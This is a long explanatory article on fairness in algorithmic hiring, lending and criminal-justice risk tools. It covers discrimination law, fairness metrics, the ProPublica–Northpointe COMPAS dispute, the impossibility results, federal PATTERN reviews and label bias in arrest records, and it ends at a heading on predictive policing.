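# Fairness principles and discriminatory outcomes in algorithmic hiring, lending and criminal justice

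## Fairness commitments, discrimination law and the measures in use

Employers, lenders and courts use software that scores people. A hiring tool ranks applicants by how well their résumés or test answers fit a job. A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. In criminal cases, a risk assessment tool estimates the chance that a defendant or prisoner will miss a court date or face a new arrest, and judges or parole boards see the estimate before they decide. Developers build most of these systems by fitting statistical models to records of past cases. A model's label is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict, such as a default, an arrest or an earlier hire.

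Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms produce worse results for people of a particular race, sex, age or other characteristic that discrimination law protects. Researchers in the field measure disparities, which are differences in outcomes between groups, whatever their cause and whether or not they are unlawful. They have documented disparities in hiring, lending and criminal justice while governments and companies were promising fair algorithms.

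### What governments and companies have promised

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI that governments agreed on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted it in May 2019. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later, and OECD ministers revised the text in 2024. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that now endorse the principles, including the European Union. Under principle 1.2, everyone who builds or operates an AI system should respect a long list of values. "Non-discrimination and equality" appears near the top of the list and "fairness" further down, between diversity and social justice, but the OECD defines neither term. Organisations should also adopt safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", which leaves the choice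 of safeguard to them.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation in 2021. In it, they called for "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes and for an effective remedy when such outcomes occur. They did not specify what to compare between groups or how large a difference counts as discriminatory.

Company principles are shorter still. The fairness principle in Microsoft's *Principles and approach* is "AI systems should treat all people fairly". In its 2018 principles, Google promised to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, but acknowledged that telling fair from unfair biases "is not always simple, and differs across cultures and societies". Google replaced that text in February 2025. Its current *AI Principles* cover the subject in three words, "avoid unfair bias", at the end of a line about testing and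 monitoring.

Several teams have counted how common these promises are. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of ethics guidelines worldwide, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 documents, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73. This category was broad, however, and also covered consistency, inclusion, diversity, accessibility, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. Companies wrote about fairness and bias much more often than about discrimination, the term with a legal meaning. Where the documents included methods for achieving fairness, these ranged from technical standards to a more diverse workforce. Audits were favoured mainly by data protection authorities.

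Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), read 36 prominent documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in every one. This is probably partly because they chose well-known texts, since a Council of Europe (2020) review of 116 documents found no principle common to all. The same review concluded that guidelines agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice". *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 such guidelines.

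Some of the vagueness comes from the concepts themselves. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls fairness, justice and equality "elusive and essentially contested concepts", and people who share an abstract idea of them can still disagree about what it requires. Jobin and colleagues also mention a less charitable explanation, that companies write soft principles to escape regulation.

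Internal company rules can be more exact than public principles. Version 2 of Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires product teams to minimise disparities in outcomes when they design systems that allocate resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The list does not include criminal justice. Each team identifies the groups at risk, picks its metrics, and writes down the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity. If the system exceeds that maximum, the team reconsiders its training data, inputs and algorithm. It then documents any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap and tells customers about the gap and those factors. Microsoft has therefore committed its teams to comparing allocation rates, but each team decides how large a gap is acceptable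 and what justifies it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law is older than any of these principles. In the United States it works with two theories.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Examples include a lender charging women more because they are women and an employer setting its screening software to reject everyone over 55. The plaintiff has to prove that the characteristic was a reason for the decision.

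Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Until 1965, Duke Power had employed Black workers at its North Carolina power station only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. From that day, the company required new employees outside the labour department to have a high-school diploma and satisfactory scores on two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina then, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. In another case the Court cited, 58 percent of white test takers and 6 percent of Black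 test takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests.

The justices left in place the lower courts' finding that these requirements were not intended to discriminate, but unanimously ruled against the company. Duke Power had never studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted good work, and white employees without diplomas who had joined before the requirements existed were doing their jobs well. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The ruling matters a good deal for algorithms because a statistical model has no motives, and it is seldom possible to prove that its developers intended to discriminate.

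Later decisions and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 turned *Griggs* into a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages that, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice or model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

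Courts and regulators have applied similar steps to lending under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact since 2025. In criminal justice, however, a defendant who challenges a risk score under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection must show a discriminatory purpose, not just a disparity in scores, because of the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Washington v. Davis*.

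The two theories can conflict. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. A developer who finds a disparity therefore cannot add points to the scores of the lower-scoring group. This may be why Microsoft tells its teams to consult a lawyer when they redesign a system to reduce a disparity.

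### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A plaintiff at the first step needs a number. In employment cases the usual one starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable result. The impact ratio compares it with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a screening tool passes 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, the four federal agencies that issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool fails the rule because it would have had to pass at least 48 women to meet it. Adverse impact is a statistical finding that may start a disparate impact inquiry, but the employer can still answer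 it with a business justification.

The ratio takes no account of sample size. If the tool passes 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is again 0.67, but had one more woman passed and one more man failed, the rates would have been equal. Analysts therefore add a significance test, which measures how surprising the gap would be if both groups had the same underlying chance of passing. A common version divides the gap between the two rates, p₁ and p₂, by its standard error:

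z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and p is the pass rate for both groups combined. With 100 people in each group, z is 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With 10 in each group, z is 0.9, and chance alone would produce it about half the time. Courts have tended to look for a gap of more than two or three standard errors.

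Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 people in each group, pass rates of 58 and 60 percent give a z of 2.9, although the impact ratio is 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold. Under their 1978 guidelines, the agencies may disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and may act on a higher one if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

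Another weakness of the impact ratio shows up mostly in lending, where approval is common. A lender that approves 98 percent of white applicants and 96 percent of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.98, even though it turns down Black applicants twice as often as white applicants.

### Group measures of fairness

An auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group to compute an impact ratio. Computer scientists have proposed many other measures, including about twenty for yes-or-no predictions, and most also require a record of what happened afterwards. Let A be a person's group. Let Ŷ = 1 if the tool flags the person as high risk and Ŷ = 0 if it does not, and let Y = 1 if the predicted event, such as a default or a new arrest, later appears in the records. P(B | C) is the probability of B among people who meet condition C.

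Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. For a risk tool, the favourable result is not being flagged, so P(Ŷ = 0 | A = a) must be the same for every group a. Demographic parity is equivalent to an impact ratio of exactly 1 for every group, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it.

A group's false positive rate is the share of its members without the predicted event whom the tool flagged as high risk, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). Its false negative rate is the share of members with the event whom the tool rated low risk, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). A tool may equalise just one of these rates across groups, or it may equalise both, which is called equalized odds.

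Predictive parity requires a high-risk label to be correct equally often in every group, so that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every a. Calibration extends this requirement from a yes-or-no label to a score S. For every value s, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) should be the same in every group, and a stricter definition also requires it to equal s. Under the stricter definition, about 30 percent of the borrowers with a 30 percent score in each group default.

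Error rates condition on the actual outcome and predictive parity on the prediction, so they matter to different people. A defendant who would not go on to commit a crime has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone like him is labeled high-risk anyway. A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how often such labels are correct.

Different fairness measures can produce very different results, as this invented example shows. A lender tests a model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. The base rate, the share of a group with a recorded default, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

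| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a recorded default | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Borrowers flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged borrowers who defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate (not flagged) | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| High-risk labels that were right | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |

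The vendor can truthfully report that the model has predictive parity and equal false negative rates, while a critic can truthfully report that the same model flags reliable borrowers in group A four times as often as reliable borrowers in group B and has an impact ratio of 0.63. Better engineering generally does not resolve the disagreement, because when base rates are unequal, an imperfect tool cannot have predictive parity and also equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

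In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness. They use the measures to diagnose possible problems and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

The available data also limit which measures anyone can compute. Error rates, predictive parity and calibration all depend on Y, the recorded outcome, which may differ from the outcome of interest, as an arrest differs from an offence. An employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job, and a lender does not see whether those it refused would have repaid. This is one reason checks of hiring tools rely so heavily on selection rates, which do not depend on Y.

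### Four kinds of finding

"Bias" covers claims that need quite different evidence. The simplest claim is that there is a raw disparity, meaning an unadjusted difference between groups. The diploma figures in *Griggs*, 34 percent against 12 percent, are an example. A raw disparity can be large and important without showing its cause, which might be the tool, the schools, who applied or a combination.

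A disparity that remains after accounting for relevant differences is stronger evidence about the decision itself. Analysts do this through statistical adjustment, comparing applicants with similar incomes or criminal records, or through experiments. In the best-known hiring experiment, described in *Testing discrimination in practice*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal, about the same increase as from eight extra years of experience.

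Even a design this clean leaves room for dispute. Employers might have reacted to the social class a name suggests or to its unfamiliarity, and some may not have noticed the names at all. Bertrand and Mullainathan offered evidence against the rival explanations, but the debate has continued.

It is difficult to decide what to hold constant when measuring discrimination. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, matched for age and education, with similar clothes and rented cars and a memorised script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. If dealers also react to clothing or manner that they associate with Black customers, the matching hid that part of the discrimination, so Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat such tightly matched results as a lower bound. Analysts face the same choice in statistical studies. An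 analyst who leaves out a relevant difference will overstate the disparity that the decision maker caused, but adjusting for a factor that past discrimination has shaped may remove some of the discrimination from the estimate.

These experiments measured discrimination by people, which is the baseline for judging software. A later survey by Bertrand and Esther Duflo listed 30 résumé studies from 15 countries and found pervasive discrimination against ethnic and racial minorities, though journals are less likely to publish studies that find no discrimination. A separate meta-analysis found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans between 1989 and 2015. A disparity in an algorithm's results does not show that the recruiter it replaced was fairer than the algorithm.

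An allegation is an unproven claim. News reports often obscure this when a US judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit. In making that decision, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Many suits then end in a settlement, typically with no admission by the defendant and no ruling on the facts.

A court or agency makes a legal finding of discrimination after weighing the evidence against a legal standard. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its requirements were related to the work. It might have won with the same pass rates if its test had been shown to predict job performance. A company can also be liable for disparate treatment of a single applicant even when its overall figures show no disparity.

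Many decisions lie between a published fairness principle and one person's application or bail hearing, and the commitment can fail at any of them. Someone picks the fairness measure. Developers train the model on past records that may reflect discrimination, choose its inputs, and settle on one model out of many that predict about equally well. Testers choose the level at which to check it, such as across all jobs or one job at a time. A recruiter, loan officer or judge then follows or overrides the score. An auditor may check the results, with whatever access the company allows, and the law determines who can complain about them and on what grounds.

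## Fairness measures that conflict: risk scores in criminal courts

The best-known dispute over fairness measures began in May 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an article concluding that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, analysed the same records and concluded that it was not, as did three criminal justice researchers. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but used different measures of fairness, and mathematicians soon proved that no realistic tool could satisfy both.

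### ProPublica's study of Broward County

COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, including age and criminal history but not race, and gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in just under 4 percent.

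They defined recidivism as a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court did not count. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest, because Northpointe's own guide told users that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. For the error rates they used 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

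| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Medium or high ratings followed by a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

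Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high rating. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low rating. ProPublica also fitted a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. After those adjustments, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a medium or high rating.

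ProPublica's reporters made an error in preparing the data. Among people whose assessment was less than two years old, they kept some with a new arrest but dropped those without one. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and made medium and high ratings look more accurate than they were. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

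### The replies

Northpointe published a 37-page critique. In a statement on its website, *Response to ProPublica*, it said that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument was that COMPAS had predictive parity. About 60 percent of defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again, whatever their race. ProPublica's own table supports this, with rates of 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

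Northpointe also objected that merging the medium and high categories inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the relative gap grows when only high scores count as positive, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

Another of ProPublica's answers was weaker. The reporters calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people who were rated medium or high risk divided by the same share among people who were not rearrested. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. They concluded that a white defendant rated medium or high was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant rated medium or high, but their own counts show the opposite. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating should change the estimate of a person's risk. In Broward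 County, the rating raises that estimate less for Black defendants, but from a higher base rate.

Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants with methods that psychologists use to check educational tests for bias. They found fairly similar rearrest rates at each COMPAS risk level. Among defendants rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. The rates were 53 and 56 percent for those rated medium, and 73 and 75 percent for those rated high. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. After they accounted for a defendant's score, age and sex, race added no statistically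 significant information about the chance of a new arrest.

Their other criticisms vary in strength. They were right that ProPublica had read too much into a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also objected that Northpointe had not designed the recidivism scores for defendants awaiting trial, but Broward County was using the scores for those defendants. They called ProPublica's split into two categories a false dichotomy because COMPAS estimates the probability that someone will reoffend, not whether they will. That is true, but a judge still has to decide whether to release the defendant.

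### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

Chouldechova (2017) explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* how both sides could be right. She uses four quantities for each group: the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR and the positive predictive value PPV, which is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.

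Take a group of N people. The number with a new arrest is pN, and the tool flags all of them except the share FNR, so the number of correct flags is

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP), where FP is the number of wrong flags,

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

The false positive rate divides these wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest. N then cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

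This identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for any tool, whoever built it and whatever data went into it. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. With a base rate of 50 percent, the false positive rate is 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40 percent. With a base rate of 20 percent, it is 0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10 percent. Counts for 1,000 people in each group confirm this:

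| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| – flagged | 300 | 120 |
| – not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| – flagged | 200 | 80 |
| – not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| Flags that were right (PPV) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

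In both groups, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

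- Calibration within groups, in the stricter sense: every score matches the actual frequency of the event in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the event have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the event have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only when the available information predicts every person's outcome perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

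Simple algebra shows why calibration conflicts with the two balance conditions. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the event and y the average score of people without it. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), so both groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0.

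Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies to any method of assigning probabilities, so experienced probation officers who estimated the probabilities themselves would face the same limit.

### Which measure should count

The proofs don't show which measure a court should care about. One group of researchers has argued that differences in false positive rates are a poor test of discrimination even when the data have no flaws.

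A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group. A hypothetical county knows every defendant's true risk of rearrest, which is either 10 or 60 percent, and flags everyone above 50 percent. In group A, 20 of every 100 people have a 60 percent risk. The county flags those 20, and 8 of them are not rearrested. Of the 80 people it does not flag, 72 are not rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who were flagged, which is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. In group B, 60 of every 100 people have a 60 percent risk, and the same calculation gives 24 out of 60, or 40 percent. The rate is four times as high in group B, even though the scores are exact and the county applies the same threshold to everyone.

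Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision maker holds two groups to different standards if detention begins at a different level of risk, or margin, for each group. A false positive rate averages over everyone past the margin, so it also depends on how many people in each group are far beyond it.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to train a model that did not use race to predict arrests for violent crime. They applied it to 3,377 defendants and simulated detaining the riskiest 30 percent. With one risk threshold for everyone, the county would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of those who were Black and 14 percent of those who were white.

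Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. In the simulation, 14 percent of the people detained would be people the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7 percent. The estimate assumes that every violent crime does the same harm and that jail harms every defendant equally, so a county that disagreed with these assumptions could reach a different answer.

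Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, added that a county can lower a group's false positive rate in ways that help nobody, such as making less accurate predictions or arresting more people. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the rates by making the scores for Black defendants so vague that the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. If prosecutors charged many more low-risk Black residents with minor drug offences and judges released them, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the calculation would include many more people who had not been flagged as high risk.

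These are good reasons not to tell a developer only to equalise false positive rates. But the measures that Northpointe and Flores and his colleagues relied on can be manipulated too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors describe a dishonest official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, white and Black defendants have the same base rate, 20 percent, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. He uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 percent. His scores are calibrated and he applies one threshold to everyone, but he detains only Black people. A lender could do something similar by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history.

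Error rates also matter because defendants bear the errors. Chouldechova considered a court that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty in a range and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black and white defendants would differ by the length of the range times the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a range of 12 months, Black defendants who were not going to be rearrested would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts, even if the score satisfied predictive parity.

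She also found that longer criminal records explained only part of the gap. Among people who had no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and type of charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. COMPAS uses many more factors than these, so the remaining gap does not prove that the tool treats race itself as a sign of risk. But it gives a county a reason to ask which other factors are responsible and whether they belong in the score.

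Narayanan (2025) takes roughly this position in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* As in his textbook with Barocas and Hardt, he treats fairness measures as diagnostics. He considers equal error rates a meaningful measure, but thinks developers should never treat any measure as a constraint to satisfy. He also thinks the COMPAS debate was too narrow, because even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, it would still have been worth asking whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, and whether defendants can understand and contest their scores.

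Unequal error rates seem best treated as a warning sign of discrimination. The infra-marginality argument shows that the gap can appear without discrimination, which is a reason to investigate before drawing a conclusion. But the argument holds only if the risk estimates are accurate. Everyone in the dispute measured risk by arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, scores calibrated to arrest records can still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

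### Why the disparities were not all unavoidable

The impossibility results show that certain fairness conditions cannot all be met at the same time. They do not determine the size of any disparity or prove that the disparities found in a particular tool were unavoidable.

The size of the gap between the two groups' false positive rates depends partly on the tool's accuracy. In the worked example, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the rates were 30 percentage points apart. For a more accurate tool with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the same identity gives rates of 10 and 2.5 percent. One rate would still be four times the other, but the gap would shrink to 7.5 points and far fewer people would be wrongly flagged in either group.

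For COMPAS, the identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the 21-point gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. If Black defendants had kept their base rate but had the same PPV and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent. The actual rate was 45 percent, mainly because a cutoff between 4 and 5 gave Black defendants a much lower false negative rate. Equal PPV and equal false negative rates would therefore still have left about 15 of the 21 points.

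Equal PPV is not mandatory either. If both groups had the error rates that COMPAS had for Broward defendants overall, 32 percent false positives and 37 percent false negatives, a medium or high rating would be right about 67 percent of the time for Black defendants and 56 percent for white ones. Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal PPV may be preferable in some cases. If PPV stayed equal and only the false positive rates were matched, COMPAS would have to miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Using separate cutoffs by race is one way to equalise both error rates, but this would treat defendants differently because of race, which the Constitution seldom permits.

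The clearest avoidable failure in Broward County was that the scores were not calibrated by sex. Women had lower rearrest rates than men with the same score. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a score of 5. No theorem ruled out fixing this, because a tool can always be calibrated if it gives up other conditions. Northpointe already sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

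### PATTERN and the federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment tool for federal prisons, which became PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk can use credits from prison programmes and work to move sooner to home confinement or supervised release, while those rated medium or high generally cannot. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Consider This Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* explains that the department must review, validate and publish the tool every year. The reviews must examine what the department calls racial and ethnic neutrality.

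PATTERN avoids the problem with women's scores in Broward County because it has separate scales for men and women. Each sex has one scale for any return to crime and another for violent crime.

The department published the first version in July 2019 and invited comments. According to the National Institute of Justice, its research agency, the department then removed two items that commenters believed made racial disparities worse. These were the prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether he had surrendered voluntarily to begin his sentence. The Bureau of Prisons began using the revised version, 1.2, in January 2020.

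A year later, outside consultants the institute had hired for the annual review found discrepancies in some of the measures behind version 1.2. They worked with the bureau's research office to correct them, creating version 1.3. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in December 2021, reported AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79. These are somewhat better than the COMPAS results in Broward County, although the populations differ.

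That review's findings on race were mixed. Compared with white prisoners, some of the general scales overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, while some of the violence scales underpredicted it for some minority groups. These are failures of calibration, a different kind of problem from the one ProPublica reported, and calibration is possible even when base rates differ. The department could in principle correct them by giving PATTERN separate scales by race, as it has for sex, but American courts are much more hostile to government classifications by race than by sex. The department therefore has to look for a remedy in the inputs, the model or the outcome the model predicts.

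In the third review, the National Institute of Justice reported that it was considering all of these, including whether a different definition of recidivism or a change in the modelling might reduce the disparities. Its fourth review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024), again covers racial and ethnic neutrality. It also adds information on individual items by race and ethnic group, which makes it easier to see where differences in the total score come from.

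Outside researchers have had less of a role in validating PATTERN. The department's library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment*, a journal article by Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2023), as the first external validation of the tool. Ryan Labrecque and Rhys Hester were also the institute's consultants for the fourth annual review.

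## Training records that carry past discrimination

Most of the measures in the COMPAS dispute compare a prediction with a recorded outcome. If the records are skewed, a tool can satisfy those measures and still treat equally risky people differently.

Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 60 percent chance of committing a new offence and the other half have a 20 percent chance. Police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in group A but only 40 percent of those in group B. The chance of a new arrest is the chance of an offence multiplied by the chance that police make an arrest for it:

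| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier half: chance of a new offence | 60% | 60% |
| Riskier half: chance of a new arrest | 48% | 24% |
| Safer half: chance of a new offence | 20% | 20% |
| Safer half: chance of a new arrest | 16% | 8% |

A model trained on arrests could predict all four arrest rates exactly and so be calibrated in both groups. But a court that detained everyone with a score above 30 percent would detain the riskier half of group A and nobody in group B, even though the two groups offend equally often. This is an example of label bias, in which records miss or misstate the real outcome more often in one group than in another. An auditor who had only the arrest records could not detect it.

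### Arrests and offences

Police arrest members of racial minorities disproportionately for drug and traffic offences, where officers have a lot of choice about whom to stop. Some researchers therefore check risk assessment tools against arrests for violent crime, which they consider a fairer record. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The share that led to an arrest was higher for white offenders in every category:

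| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. Memphis police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white offender, which pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

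A tool trained on Tennessee arrests would probably underestimate the risk of people in Memphis. For drug offences, it could easily overestimate risk instead. A developer therefore can't correct for label bias by assuming that arrest records always overstate offending by Black people. Fogliato and colleagues warn that equalising a fairness measure on arrest data may increase the disparity in predictions of actual offending. The problem also affects the inputs, because a defendant's criminal record consists of earlier arrests and convictions.

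These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The figures also count most Hispanic people as white.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

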